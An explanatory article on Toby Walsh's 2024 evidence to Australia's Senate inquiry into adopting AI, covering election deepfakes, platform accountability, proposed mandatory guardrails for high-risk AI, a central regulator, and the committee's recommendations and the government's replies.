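# Toby Walsh's evidence to Australia's Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (2024)

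## The Senate inquiry and Toby Walsh's part in it

In May 2024 Toby Walsh, a professor of artificial intelligence at the University of New South Wales (UNSW), gave evidence to a committee of the Australian Senate, the upper house of the federal parliament. The committee was looking into the spread of AI in Australia and what the government should do about it. Walsh wanted more regulation and more public investment. The committee published two reports, in October and November 2024, and the government answered both in March 2026.

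### The committee

A select committee is a temporary committee of senators that the Senate creates to inquire into one subject and report. It can invite written evidence, known as submissions, question witnesses in public, and publish the submissions and testimony. It then makes recommendations, which ministers are free to ignore. It cannot pass a law or spend public money. To influence policy through the committee, a witness like Walsh had to persuade the senators to take up his point, and the government then had to choose to act on it.

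The Senate created the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence on 26 March 2024. Its seven terms of reference, which open the Australian Senate's *Introduction and background*, the first chapter of the final report, were:

- recent trends and opportunities, particularly in generative AI (systems that produce text, images, sound or computer code on request);
- risks and harms, including bias, discrimination and error;
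- what other countries were doing about those risks;
- uses of AI that would benefit citizens, the environment or the economy;
- ways to foster a responsible AI industry in Australia;
- threats to democracy and to trust in institutions from generative AI;
- the environmental impact of the technology.

That is a very wide brief for an inquiry that had, at first, less than six months to run.

Six senators sat on the committee. Tony Sheldon of the governing Labor Party was chair, and David Shoebridge of the Greens was deputy chair. James McGrath and Linda Reynolds came from the opposition Coalition, and David Pocock was an independent. Fatima Payman held the second Labor place when Walsh appeared, and Lisa Darmanin replaced her on 4 July 2024. Another Labor senator, Varun Ghosh, took part without holding one of the six places. Labor had only two of the six votes, so it could not adopt a report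 without support from other members.

The printed final report, the Australian Senate's *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024), wrongly lists Reynolds as a Labor senator. The Australian Senate's *Members* page correctly lists her as a Liberal. Reynolds and McGrath wrote a dissent from the final report, so anyone relying on the printed list would think that a government senator had disagreed with her own side.

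Two days before the committee's first deadline of 19 September 2024, the Senate extended it to 26 November so that the committee could consider any effects of generative AI on the United States election of 5 November. The committee meanwhile published an interim report, which dealt only with AI and democracy and made five recommendations. The final report made 13, on subjects including regulation, local industry, work, automated decisions and the environment. The final report's opening chapter dates the interim report to 10 October 2023, which must be a misprint, since the committee did not exist until March 2024. The Australian Senate's *Interim report* (2024) is dated October 2024, and *Senate AI inquiry worried at threat to Australian democracy* (Muscat, 2024) covered it on 11 October 2024.

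By the committee's own count it received 245 public submissions. (The last entry on its list, number 245, is confidential, so the public total is probably one lower.) They came from AI companies, unions, universities, government departments, artists' associations and a good many private citizens. The committee then held six public hearings:

| Date (2024) | Place | Among the witnesses |
| --- | --- | --- |
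| 20 May | Canberra | the national science agency CSIRO, the Australian Electoral Commission |
| 21 May | Sydney | Toby Walsh, the corporate regulator ASIC, the Australian Council of Trade Unions |
| 16 July | Canberra | the Law Council of Australia, Adobe, voice actors |
| 17 July | Canberra | Australian AI firms, doctors and nurses |
| 16 August | Canberra | Amazon, Google, Microsoft, government departments |
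| 11 September | Canberra | Meta |

Walsh spoke in May 2024, on the second day of hearings, almost three months before the committee questioned Amazon, Google and Microsoft. The government didn't publish its detailed proposals for binding rules on AI until September, so his evidence was not a reply to the companies or to those proposals.

The Australian Government (2026) dated its response March 2026, about sixteen months after the final report and long after the federal election that the interim report was meant to precede. The response covers both reports in a single document and groups its answers under seven themes, including AI capability, safety and regulation, and elections. Each theme opens with the numbers of the recommendations it covers, but the text beneath describes policy in general terms, so readers often have to work out whether the government accepted or rejected a particular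 recommendation.

### Walsh and the policy debate before the hearing

Walsh is chief scientist of the UNSW AI Institute. A biography UNSW released through the press-release service Medianet (2026) also gives his title as Scientia Professor of AI, a rank the university keeps for its most distinguished researchers. At the start of 2024 he held a fellowship from the Australian Research Council, the government's research funder, to work on "trustworthy AI". He often writes and speaks for the general public, and his books include *Machines Behaving Badly*, on the morality of AI. His field depends partly on public grants, so he may have an interest in the extra public spending on AI research that he asks for, though that doesn't make him wrong.

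The government had been working on AI policy for about a year when the Senate inquiry began. In mid-2023 it ran a consultation called *Safe and responsible AI in Australia*, which asked whether existing law had gaps and how to fill them. The consultation drew 510 submissions, 447 of them public, and Walsh contributed to several. The government published an interim response in January 2024. According to the Australian Senate's summary, the government accepted that existing laws did not do enough to prevent harms from AI. It would consider mandatory duties for people who develop or use high-risk AI, and leave low-risk uses largely alone. The government had not decided whether any such duties would come through amendments to existing rules or a new law specific to AI, according to iTnews' *Gov considers mandatory guardrails for AI*. Its immediate steps were a voluntary safety standard, voluntary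 labelling and watermarking of AI-generated material, and a group of expert advisers.

This approach depended on the term "high-risk AI", meaning AI whose use could seriously harm people or society and which the law would therefore regulate more strictly. Nobody had settled the threshold. A spam filter plainly falls below it, while a facial recognition system that helps police pick out suspects plausibly falls above it. General-purpose AI models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, were harder to classify. People can use them for many purposes, including ones the developer never intended, so a regulator cannot judge their risk simply from their intended purpose.

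Soon after the interim response came out, Walsh published his reaction in *Is the Australian government doing enough to mitigate AI risks?*, which is the best guide to his position before the hearing. He welcomed the response and thought its immediate steps were "all good ideas", but called the whole "a little light and a little late".

Walsh's concern about lateness was partly about elections. He wrote that more than four billion people would be able to vote in 2024, and that deepfakes had already appeared in campaigns in Argentina and Slovakia. A deepfake is an AI-generated image, video or audio recording that realistically shows a person saying or doing something they did not. The committee's definition also includes realistic images of people who don't exist. Walsh doubted that voluntary guidelines would be enough to protect elections, at a time when many technology companies were cutting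 the staff who worked on the problem. He also compared Australia's pace with that of the European Union, which had begun drafting its AI law in 2020.

He thought the government's response was light because it identified serious risks but offered few concrete steps to avoid them. His examples of such risks were an AI system that discriminates over who gets a job interview, and biased facial recognition that wrongly puts still more Indigenous people in prison. Finally, he said the government had failed to address "the risk of missing out", and compared Australia's spending on AI with Britain's much larger sums. The article already covers deepfakes and underinvestment, two of the themes he took to the Senate in May. It also shows his impatience with voluntary measures, though he did not yet call for a central AI regulator.

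### Adviser and witness at once

In February 2024 the industry minister, Ed Husic, announced a temporary AI Expert Group of twelve people with backgrounds in law, ethics and technology. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *New artificial intelligence expert group* lists Walsh as a member. The group first met on 2 February and was to run until 30 June. It was to consider how to define "high risk", what mandatory guardrails (binding duties on testing, transparency and accountability) might apply to high-risk systems, and which legal mechanisms could impose them. The terms of reference, as quoted in the Copyright Agency's *Government announces temporary AI reference group* (2024), referred to "immediate work to develop options for mandatory guardrails".

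The hearing on 21 May fell within that period, so Walsh was advising the government on how to regulate high-risk AI while publicly telling a Senate committee what the government should do about AI. This was not improper, and three other members of the group also gave evidence to the inquiry. Edward Santow of the University of Technology Sydney appeared on the same day as Walsh, and Bill Simpson-Young of the Gradient Institute had appeared the day before. The barrister Angus Lang appeared for the Law Council in July, after the group's term had ended.

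Walsh's double role makes his influence harder to trace. In a 2026 speech that Information Age reported, he described the experts' advice to the government as "given at no cost, and in private". Where government policy after May 2024 resembles what he told the senators, the idea may have reached ministers through his evidence, through his advice in the Expert Group, through one of the group's other eleven members, or from somewhere else.

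The 2024–25 budget included a permanent AI advisory body to carry on the group's work. According to Information Age, the government spent $188,000 choosing 12 nominees from 275 applicants, then quietly dropped the plan in August 2025.

### The written and the spoken evidence

Two pieces of evidence are connected with Walsh, and they do not have the same standing. The first is Submission 59. *Submissions and additional information*, the appendix that lists everything the committee received, lists it under the UNSW AI Institute and names no individual. The committee named people who submitted in their own right or alongside their institution. Submission 69, for instance, is from "Professor Edward Santow, Human Technology Institute, UTS". As the UNSW institute's chief scientist, Walsh may well have written or signed Submission 59, but the list doesn't establish that he did, so the submission's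 requests should be attributed to the institute.

Other parts of the university also sent submissions. Number 240 came from the School of Art and Design. Number 104, which Walsh did not write, was a joint submission by the Allens Hub for Technology Law and Innovation and the Disability Innovation Institute. The UNSW Allens Hub's *Submission to Senate Select Committee on Adopting AI* summarises its main points, which include the benefits of AI for people with disabilities when they help to design the systems. It also urged lawmakers to design reforms that treat problems such as discrimination and disinformation as wider than any one technology. That advice is somewhat at odds with having a regulator devoted to AI, so attributing Submission 104 to Walsh would also make his position less clear.

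The spoken evidence is more clearly Walsh's own. The committee's witness list shows him as the only person appearing for the institute at the Grace Hotel in Sydney on 21 May 2024. He tabled no documents and sent no written answers afterwards to questions from senators, unlike ASIC and the Tech Council of Australia, which both did so after the same hearing.

The Committee Hansard is the official transcript of a hearing, and its page numbers can differ between the proof and final versions. The best-known parts of Walsh's evidence come from two shorter sources, both of which include only selections from a longer session. The Australian Senate's *Impacts of AI on democracy*, the second chapter of the committee's interim report, quotes him on social media platforms. Dudley-Nicholson's AAP news report, *AI race being lost in climate of fear, inquiry told*, covers his remarks on investment and on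 a regulator. She quotes him directly on investment but paraphrases him on the regulator, writing that he "called for the federal government to consider creating a central AI regulator". It is hard to tell from that wording how firmly he pressed the idea or what powers he had in mind.

According to the same press report, Simon Bush, head of the Australian Information Industry Association, told the senators that the government was putting its time and energy into a regulatory model when it should have been asking how to foster innovation. Walsh shared Bush's worry about falling behind, but did not see regulation as the cause.

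Walsh argued to the committee that social media platforms should be held accountable for the harm deepfakes do. He also said that AI needs regulation and that the government should consider setting up a central regulator. He saw missing out on AI's benefits as the biggest risk facing Australia, because other governments were investing billions of dollars in research and development while Australia's was not.

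## Election deepfakes and the responsibility of social media platforms

The Australian Senate's interim report briefly quotes Walsh's argument about platforms. He told the senators that deepfakes, "on their own, are not particularly harmful". He said the harm came from social media platforms, which put deepfakes "in front of millions of eyeballs", and concluded that "we have to hold the social media platforms a bit more accountable".

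Walsh's conclusion depends on an unstated premise that a company that supplies the audience for a fake should be held responsible for the harm, even if somebody else made the fake. Many legal systems reject this premise. A UNESCO guide for election officials, which the committee cited, notes that many jurisdictions treat platforms as carriers of other people's content, with no editorial responsibility for it. People don't generally blame a telephone company for what callers say. The best reply on Walsh's behalf is probably that social media platforms do more than carry messages, because their software also chooses which posts to promote to which users.

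In the quoted words, Walsh proposes no rule for elections, such as a deadline for taking down fakes, a penalty or a ban, and the committee did not attribute any such proposal to him elsewhere in the chapter. Other witnesses were more specific. For example, the advocacy group Reset.Tech suggested requiring generative AI platforms to prevent people from making deepfakes of parliamentary candidates.

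### Testing the premises

In January 2024, shortly before New Hampshire's presidential primary, voters there received automated phone calls in what sounded like President Biden's voice, urging them not to vote. The Australian Electoral Commission's *AEC Submission to the Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) lists the case first among its overseas examples and describes the voice as a probable AI clone. The calls did not depend on social media, so a law aimed only at social media platforms would not have covered them. A broader version of Walsh's point still holds, since the recording would have done no harm if it had stayed on its maker's computer, but the companies in a position to stop it were telephone companies.

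Sexual deepfakes are a bigger problem for Walsh's first premise. A man who makes a sexual fake of a woman and sends it to her, or to three of her colleagues, has done serious harm. This matters for elections too. Deakin Law School told the committee that deepfake harassment harms women in public life more than men, and the committee quoted Clare McGlynn, a legal expert on online abuse, on the use of deepfakes against women politicians. In August 2024 parliament made clear that the offence of sharing sexual material without consent covers AI-generated images. That law targets the person who shares the image, which seems right when the audience is small. Walsh may have had only political disinformation in mind, and his premise is much more plausible there.

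His argument is strongest for a fake released just before polling day. Many Australians vote early, and the lawyer Andrew Ray, whose work the committee cited, pointed out that a deepfake released during early voting leaves a politician almost no time to respond before people vote. In September 2023, the month of Slovakia's national election, an audio clip appeared on Facebook in which a party leader and a journalist seemed to discuss illicit election tactics. Both challenged it immediately, and the clip later turned out to be synthetic. A platform can stop recommending a clip within minutes, while a court can't do much in the hours before a vote. In such cases, accountability has to mean a duty to act quickly, because a fine imposed a year later would not change the votes already cast.

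### The gap in electoral law

Australian federal electoral law mostly regulates the identification of speakers, and does little to regulate whether what they say is true. Section 321D of the Commonwealth Electoral Act 1918 requires certain material meant to influence how people vote to carry an "authorisation", a statement identifying who approved the content and where to contact them. The Australian Electoral Commission's *Review of the Commonwealth Electoral (Authorisation of Voter Communication) Determination 2021* (2026) explains that the duty covers paid advertisements, printed items such as leaflets and posters, and anything communicated by or for candidates, parties and other regulated campaigners. An unpaid post by a private citizen may therefore need no authorisation. Section 329 regulates content, but only material likely to mislead people about casting their vote.

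If a party published an AI-generated video in the last week of a campaign in which the prime minister tells voters that polling day is Sunday, when it is Saturday, that could be an offence under section 329, because people who believe the video may miss the vote. If the party instead used the same software to make the prime minister promise a ban on gambling advertisements, a policy he has never announced, and included a proper authorisation, the video would satisfy section 321D. It probably wouldn't breach section 329 either, since it would mislead viewers about whom to vote for, but not about when or how to vote.

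Tom Rogers, then the electoral commissioner, confirmed this reading to the senators and added that the courts had interpreted section 329 very narrowly. The prime minister in the example would have to seek an injunction himself, or sue under private law. Ray thought this inadequate. Because people can easily upload a deepfake again, he wanted a lasting injunction against republication and a power to make the publisher correct the record.

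Such fakes already exist. InnovationAus' *Inquiry stops short of election ban on AI deepfakes* reported that Senator Pocock had used AI to make videos of the prime minister and the opposition leader to prove his point. The New Daily's *David Pocock versus artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a fake video from 2024 in which a prime minister promises to ban gambling ads.

The Electoral Commission might not catch even a fake about voting itself. No law required labels on AI-generated electoral material, so the Commission expected to depend on other people to identify it. In the Australian Electoral Commission's *Opening Statement* (2024), Rogers told the committee that his staff had neither the legal tools nor the technical capability to deter, detect or deal adequately with false AI content about the election process.

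### Bans, platform duties and watermarks

Several witnesses pointed to South Korea as a model. In December 2023 its parliament banned people from making, editing, distributing, screening or posting deepfakes for campaign purposes in the 90 days before an election. The country's election commission reportedly detected 388 items that broke the new law before the general election of 10 April 2024, and the committee noted that they had been taken down. This shows that officials enforced the ban, but it's hard to say how well it worked without knowing how many fakes they missed or how many voters saw the 388 before they were removed.

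Edward Santow told the committee that the South Korean approach combined the law with money for the regulator to enforce it and close contact with social media companies, so that illegal material came down quickly. Even a ban aimed at the makers of deepfakes therefore relied on platforms to remove them. This supports Walsh's focus on distribution, though not his apparent view that the fakes themselves do little harm.

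Duties on platforms work even when a deepfake's maker is anonymous or in another country. Reset.Tech complained that platforms were deciding minute by minute how to manage the risks of generative AI, without having to explain those decisions to Australian regulators or change them. The Centre for the Public Square, part of the think tank Per Capita, called the industry's voluntary code on disinformation, in place since 2021, ineffectual.

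In September 2024 the government introduced a misinformation bill that would have given platforms new obligations and the communications regulator new powers, including over AI-generated political material. According to AdNews' *Parliamentary inquiry chair says digital platforms need to be accountable for disinformation*, platforms that allowed harmful misinformation and disinformation would have faced fines of millions of dollars. Committee chair Tony Sheldon presented the bill as the way to hold platforms accountable.

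Ray warned that making platforms answer for content could harm democratic institutions. A company that risks a large fine for leaving up a fake, and nothing for removing a genuine video or a joke, will remove too much. Walsh's argument doesn't really require that kind of liability. If the harm comes from pushing a fake to millions of people, a law could make platforms stop recommending a disputed clip, or disclose how their recommendations work, without making them liable for every false post. Walsh's quoted words don't make clear which of these he wanted.

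Watermarking embeds a signal in AI-generated material to identify its origin. Some watermarks are visible, but most can be read only by software. Google told the committee it was committed to watermarking content from its products, while Amazon described its own watermarking technology as incomplete. The Tech Council of Australia supported watermarking but warned that bad actors might forge watermarks. Determined bad actors can also remove them or use tools that don't add them. Invisible watermarks don't help someone scrolling past a video on a phone, but they are more useful to platforms that check uploads automatically. The Australian branch of an engineers' body, the IEEE Society on Social Implications of Technology, proposed gradually increasing the pressure on platforms to exclude or demote material that fails such checks.

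Any of these laws would have to respect the implied freedom of political communication. Australia has no constitutional bill of rights, but its High Court has found that the constitution implies this freedom, which limits the laws that parliament can pass. A restriction must therefore be proportionate to the threat. A ban would need to allow satire, and a labelling rule should be easier to defend because the speaker can still publish. Lorraine Finlay, the human rights commissioner, asked for precise definitions and enough transparency for citizens to see how officials were applying the law. Google's Lucinda Longcroft said that nobody should be able to apply such a law in a partisan way. Google would have had to comply with it, but her concern was reasonable. The UNSW Allens Hub pointed to India, where the government's rules for online media had increased executive power and censorship.

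Somebody would also have to decide which videos broke the law, and Rogers did not want the AEC to do it. He saw "a real risk of ruining the AEC's neutrality" if it had to rule on the truth of political claims, and he was willing to act only on material that misleads people about the act of voting. The AEC counts the votes, so the losing side has to trust it. If it had spent the campaign ordering one party to withdraw its advertisements, that party's supporters might not accept the result.

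### What the committee recommended

The committee cited Walsh only once in the chapter, under the heading "Voluntary measures". The same part of the chapter covers the industry group DIGI's case for voluntary commitments and a 2024 accord in which 25 technology companies promised to combat deceptive election content. Walsh called for platforms to be held accountable and had already expressed doubts about voluntary guidelines in January 2024, but the placement of his remark could easily lead readers to think he supported the voluntary approach.

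The committee, too, was "unconvinced" that voluntary codes would be comprehensive or robust enough, but it still recommended them for the coming election while the government looked into stricter rules. The two Coalition members, McGrath and Reynolds, responded in their *Dissenting report*. The government organised its March 2026 reply by theme, so the last column of the table pairs each recommendation with the closest passage.

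| Committee's recommendation | Coalition senators | Government's reply |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Voluntary codes on watermarking AI content and recording its origin, before the next election | Not opposed in principle; final position to wait for the US election | A December 2025 guide for businesses on disclosing AI content |
| 2. A review of possible rules on political deepfakes, including mandatory codes for AI developers and platforms and bans during election periods, with a legislative response before the election of the 49th Parliament | Would welcome a review; opposed to a rushed law | Will consider changes after a parliamentary inquiry into the 2025 election |
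| 3. Any such laws to fit with the mandatory guardrails, the misinformation bill and planned laws on truth in political advertising | Strongly opposed | Points to a 2024 bill on electoral communications |
| 4. The mandatory guardrails to cover AI used in elections and politics | Not opposed in principle; final position to wait for the US election | Will build on existing laws |
| 5. Better AI literacy | Not opposed; wanted the Opposition consulted | An expanded voter-information campaign and a promised media literacy strategy |

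The second recommendation calls for a review before the election of the 49th Parliament, which is due by 2028, as Information Age explained. InnovationAus wrongly reported that the review was due before May 2025, the deadline for electing the 48th Parliament, which made the recommendation seem about three years more urgent than it was.

The committee thought there was probably too little time to design a law properly and consult on it before the 2025 election. It also wanted broad political support and did not yet know who would enforce a ban. These are good reasons for care, but they are in tension with its own finding that attempts to spread disinformation with AI at that election were a "near certainty".

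McGrath and Reynolds objected most strongly to officials judging what is true. They called the misinformation bill "dystopian" and argued that the public and civil society should deal with false statements. They also attacked proposals that would give social media companies a financial incentive to silence people. This objection directly challenges Walsh's position and is a stronger form of Ray's concern about liability.

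Two crossbench senators thought the committee had been too timid. *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock* proposed a law banning generative AI from election material before the 2025 vote, followed by mandatory codes. Pocock wrote that Australia had held 47 federal elections without the technology and could hold another. His proposed ban covered "any generative AI content", so it might have applied to a harmless AI-drawn illustration on a leaflet. That breadth would have made the ban harder to defend in court.

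Shoebridge (2024), in *Additional comments from the Australian Greens*, proposed a narrower measure, a temporary ban on "unauthorised" AI videos of candidates. It would have run from the formal start of the election until the day after it, with exemptions for parody, satire, fair criticism and news reporting. By "unauthorised" he presumably meant made without the candidate's consent. If the word had its usual meaning in electoral law, the ban would not have covered the authorised deepfakes that he complained were legal.

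The committee returned to the subject in its final report, after the American election. It found that AI appeared to have had no significant effect on the course or outcome of the election, and that there had been relatively few reports of political deepfakes. Some of the more notable incidents didn't involve AI, including fake videos of ballot fraud on social media and hoax bomb threats to polling places. The fake videos fit Walsh's argument fairly well, since their reach mattered more than the technology behind them. The bomb threats, like the New Hampshire calls, didn't depend on social media to do harm. The committee endorsed its five recommendations again and stressed that social media platforms should be held accountable for the content they publish. This was close to what Walsh had asked for, but the committee didn't make it a new recommendation.

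### After the reports

On 24 November 2024, two days before the final report was due, the government abandoned the misinformation bill, its main attempt to make platforms more accountable, because it could not get enough votes in the Senate. Pocock (2024), in *Additional comments from Senator David Pocock*, complained that the government had not acted on the interim report's first two recommendations either.

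The remaining proposal was the Electoral Communications Bill, which the government had also introduced in 2024. The bill would have prohibited people from authorising inaccurate and misleading electoral material, and required a statement on anything modified with digital technology, including AI. In the gambling example, the party would have had to label its video and might have broken the law by authorising it at all. Pocock wanted to amend the bill to ban AI in electoral material outright. Parliament had not passed the bill when the 2025 election was called, so it lapsed, and Australians voted under the law that Rogers had described to the committee a year earlier.

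According to the Australian Government's reply, the Electoral Integrity Assurance Taskforce, a group of federal agencies, found that AI had not interfered with the running of the election and was unlikely to have affected trust in the results. This finding is reassuring about the kind of fake that section 329 covers, but it doesn't show whether AI-generated material misled voters about candidates or their policies.

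In the same reply, the government focused mainly on education in its answer on elections. It came closest to Walsh's request in the part on AI safety, where it promised to legislate a "Digital Duty of Care" that would require technology companies to have systems to prevent a range of online harms. Such a duty concerns how a platform operates, so it could limit the mass distribution that Walsh objected to without an official ruling on each video. The government did not say whether the duty would cover election deepfakes.

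Pocock introduced another bill against deepfakes in November 2025. The Electoral Commission raised the possibility of labels in its September 2026 review of the authorisation rules. The commissioner can decide how authorisations must appear and exempt some kinds of material, but only parliament can extend the requirement to other material. A label introduced this way would probably reach parties and candidates but not an anonymous account overseas.

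The law still had this gap in October 2026, when Rogers's successor, Jeff Pope, appeared before another parliamentary committee on AI. The Queenslander's *‘Biting heads off puppies’* (2026) reports that Kate Chaney MP asked him about deepfakes of the prime minister handing over a bag of cash and biting the head off a puppy. Pope said the Commission had no power to contain either, but could act on a fake in which a senior politician gave false instructions for filling in a ballot paper. He suggested a legal requirement to label deepfakes, but warned that a complete ban might breach the implied freedom of political communication.

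Political parties have also used deepfakes, mostly in state politics, which federal electoral law doesn't govern. Bill Browne, in The Point's *As nation loses its way on AI-generated deepfakes* (2026), describes a Liberal deepfake campaign in Victoria based on rumours that the Labor premier naps during the working day. Labor answered with a Halloween-themed video of its opponents supposedly threatening to "Americanise" health care. The Point is an initiative of the Australia Institute, which campaigns for truth-in-advertising laws, so Browne has a side in the debate, but the advertisements are real. A policy that relies mainly on platforms could leave a foreign company to decide whether such an advertisement from a major party stays up during a campaign. New South Wales votes in 2027, and The Point's *NSW heads towards election without laws against misleading political ads* (2026) reports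 that neither its government nor its opposition has committed to a law against misleading political advertising.

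## Binding rules for high-risk AI and a central regulator

Walsh also asked the government to consider a central regulator for AI as a whole. Dudley-Nicholson described the regulator's job as governing the use of AI, which could mean licensing products, investigating complaints, fining companies or just coordinating existing agencies.

She did not report Walsh asking for mandatory guardrails at the hearing, and the committee attributed no such request to him in its chapter on regulation. He very probably favoured binding duties, since he had complained in January 2024 that the government's response was light, and in May he belonged to the expert group developing options for mandatory guardrails. But a regulator and a set of duties are separate proposals. A government could set up a central regulator to enforce only existing laws, or it could create new duties for existing agencies to enforce.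 Britain had chosen to work through its existing regulators, with some central coordination.

### The other witnesses on 21 May

Simon Bush of the Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA) thought the government's long consultation was part of the problem. He told senators that Australia ranked second-last in the world for deploying AI and that Australians were among the people most worried about it. He said the government was promoting "a fear and risk narrative" by proposing regulations to stop harm.

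Bush's association, the AIIA, was more supportive of regulation in its *Submission to the Select Committee on adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024), dated four days before the hearing. It supported AI regulation as long as the framework was responsive and kept up with the technology. Bush seems to have objected mainly to the length and tone of the government's process.

Low adoption doesn't show that Walsh was right about its cause. In its 2023 discussion paper, the government also noted that Australians were slow to adopt AI, but it attributed this partly to low public trust, which better safeguards might raise. Evidence of whether people used AI more or less after their country regulated it would help decide between these explanations. There was little such evidence in May 2024, since even the European Union's AI Act did not come into force until August.

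Joe Longo, chair of the corporate regulator ASIC, took a less clear position. Dudley-Nicholson wrote that he called for dedicated laws, but she quoted him as saying that "maybe" Australia needed more regulation and that "we just don't know what it looks like". In his prepared statement, *Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence, 21 May 2024*, Longo (2024) stressed that the laws ASIC administers are technology neutral, so a company director has the same duties whether a person or an AI system produces the outcome. ASIC had already taken an insurer to court over its use of AI in setting premiums.

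That case is probably the day's best argument against a central regulator, because an existing agency that understood insurance could act under existing law. But it could act only after the insurer had set the premiums. Longo did not share Bush's view that regulation holds back innovation, or at least he wanted the senators to hear the other side. The documents he tabled included a paper by the legal scholar Anu Bradford, *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*.

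Peter Lewis of the Centre of the Public Square supported a central regulator and thought it could also deal with copyright and compensation for creators. This would have made the job much bigger, because deciding what a company owes a novelist for training on her books is closer to a tribunal's work than to the safety checks that engineers and doctors would do on a medical system. The committee treated the two subjects separately in its final report. On copyright, it recommended more consultation and a duty on developers to disclose and pay for the works they use.

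### The proposals of September 2024

Four months after the hearing, the government published a consultation paper, *Introducing mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings*. It proposed ten duties for the organisations that develop high-risk AI and those that deploy it, meaning put it to use. In short, they would have to:

1. set up and publish a process for accountability, including who is responsible for complying with the rules;
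2. identify risks and reduce them;
3. protect their systems and manage the quality and origin of their data;
4. test models and systems, and keep monitoring them in use;
5. make sure that people can oversee a system and step in;
6. tell users about AI-enabled decisions, interactions with AI and AI-generated content;
7. give people affected by a system a way to challenge it;
8. share information about data, models and systems with other organisations in the supply chain;
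9. keep records that outsiders can use to check compliance;
10. assess and certify that they comply.

Most of these duties apply before anyone has been hurt. The government favoured prevention because AI can spread harm quickly across the economy and can harm whole groups as well as individuals.

The government proposed a set of principles for deciding which uses were high-risk. Regulators would consider possible harm to people's rights, health, safety and legal position, to groups such as cultural communities, and to the economy, society, the environment and the rule of law. They would also consider how severe and widespread the harm could be. The government asked whether a fixed list of uses would work better, and how either approach should apply to general-purpose models.

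It offered three ways to make the duties binding. Parliament could write them into existing laws for each field, pass a framework law and amend existing laws to fit it, or pass a single AI Act for the whole economy.

### A hiring tool under each option

Suppose a retailer receives 2,000 applications for 50 warehouse jobs and buys software from an overseas company to rank them. The software has learned from the retailer's past hiring, when managers mostly chose men, so it ranks women lower. The government's 2023 discussion paper gave recruitment algorithms that favour men as an example of AI bias, and Walsh used a similar example in January 2024.

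Sex discrimination in hiring is already illegal in Australia. But a woman whom a retailer's hiring software ranks 1,400th out of 2,000 applicants receives only a rejection. She doesn't know that software ranked her, and she can't see the other applicants' results, which would reveal the pattern of discrimination. The retailer may not have noticed it either. Under the guardrails, the software company would have to test its product, and the retailer would have to tell applicants that it uses the software and give them a way to challenge the result. The three options differ in which law contains these duties and who enforces them.

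If parliament amended the existing laws for each field, it would add the duties to discrimination and employment law. The retailer would deal with agencies it already knows. The overseas software company might not be covered, because those laws are mostly about employers. If the company sold the same ranking method to landlords, the states would also have to amend their tenancy laws.

Under a framework law, parliament would define high-risk AI and the duties attached to it once, then amend discrimination and employment law to apply them. Employers and landlords would face the same definitions, but gaps would remain wherever parliament had not yet amended the relevant law.

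A single AI Act could bind the software company and the retailer directly, whatever their industry. The drawback is that the retailer could have to answer for the same ranking under both the AI Act and discrimination law.

A central regulator would be most useful if many employers, say 50, had bought the same hiring software. An agency that received a rejected applicant's complaint would see it as an isolated case, while a central regulator could demand the software company's test results and order one correction for all 50 employers. The regulator would know less about discrimination than the Human Rights Commission, and the two would have to agree on which of them acts first. Parliament could create such a regulator under any of the three options, but the case for one is strongest under an AI Act, because no existing agency supervises AI in every industry.

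### What the committee chose

The Australian Senate committee called for an AI Act in the first recommendation of its final report. It rejected only adapting existing laws because it thought this would produce inconsistent, siloed rules. It also saw merit in a framework law, but preferred a single Act because people's rights could "fall through the cracks" if parliament reformed one area at a time, and because parliament would have to keep updating many different laws as the technology changed. The committee accepted that an Act might duplicate other laws and said the government should try to minimise this.

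The committee also argued that an Act would be consistent with what the EU, Canada, Britain and the United States were doing or intended to do. This was its weakest reason, because only the EU had a comprehensive AI law in force. By the committee's own account, Canada's bill was still before parliament, Britain had only announced an intention to legislate, and the American approach relied more on guidelines than on enforcement.

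The committee's second recommendation was to define high-risk AI by principles, supplemented by a non-exhaustive list of examples. The principles would cover new uses that a list would miss, and the examples would make it clearer to companies whether the law covered them. The Law Council and the Tech Council, which represent different interests, both supported this combination. If the list included hiring tools, the retailer would not have to work out whether ranking applicants affects their rights seriously enough to count as high-risk. Recommendation 5 might not cover the retailer's tool, because it applies to AI that affects "the rights of people at work" and job applicants are not yet at work.

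The third recommendation was the most contentious. The committee wanted the list to include general-purpose models, whatever people use them for. It was plainly annoyed with the companies that make them. Amazon told the committee that it does not disclose the specific sources of its training data. Meta didn't answer when senators asked whether it had trained its AI on private messages from Messenger and WhatsApp. The committee also cited an index in which Stanford researchers scored models on transparency in May 2024. Out of 100, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 49, Google's Gemini 47 and Amazon's Titan 41.

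Secrecy is a good reason to require disclosure, but it doesn't make every use of a model dangerous. The recommendation is also hard to reconcile with a risk-based approach, which is supposed to leave low-risk uses largely alone. A better argument for it is that developers can't foresee all the uses of a general-purpose model, so somebody should test it before thousands of other businesses build on it. The committee dismissed complaints about the cost by saying that firms able to develop these models can afford to comply. Google can, but a university that releases a small language model for free may not be able to.

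The committee did not take up the idea of a central AI regulator in any of the 13 recommendations in the Parliament of Australia's *Final report* (2024), although somebody would have had to enforce the AI Act. The nearest is recommendation 12, which supports a body to monitor automated decisions in government services, but such a body would have no power over the retailer. The idea for it came from the royal commission into Robodebt, a scheme that unlawfully claimed debts from welfare recipients.

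Only the Coalition senators dissented. McGrath and Reynolds did not rule out an AI Act, but they wanted guardrails for the whole economy only as a last resort. Lorraine Finlay, the human rights commissioner, had similarly told the committee that the government should adapt existing laws where it could and then identify the gaps that needed specific rules. Shoebridge and Pocock wrote additional comments, and Pocock used his to press for action on deepfakes. FST Media's *FSU backs Senate Committee’s key AI enforcement recommendations* quoted the Finance Sector Union calling the report "a major step towards proper AI regulation".

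### Walsh's influence on the recommendations

There is little sign that Walsh's evidence led to any of this. The government was already considering mandatory duties in January 2024, four months before he spoke, and it published the option the committee chose four months after he spoke. The committee based its third recommendation largely on its dealings with Amazon, Google and Meta, which it questioned in August and September.

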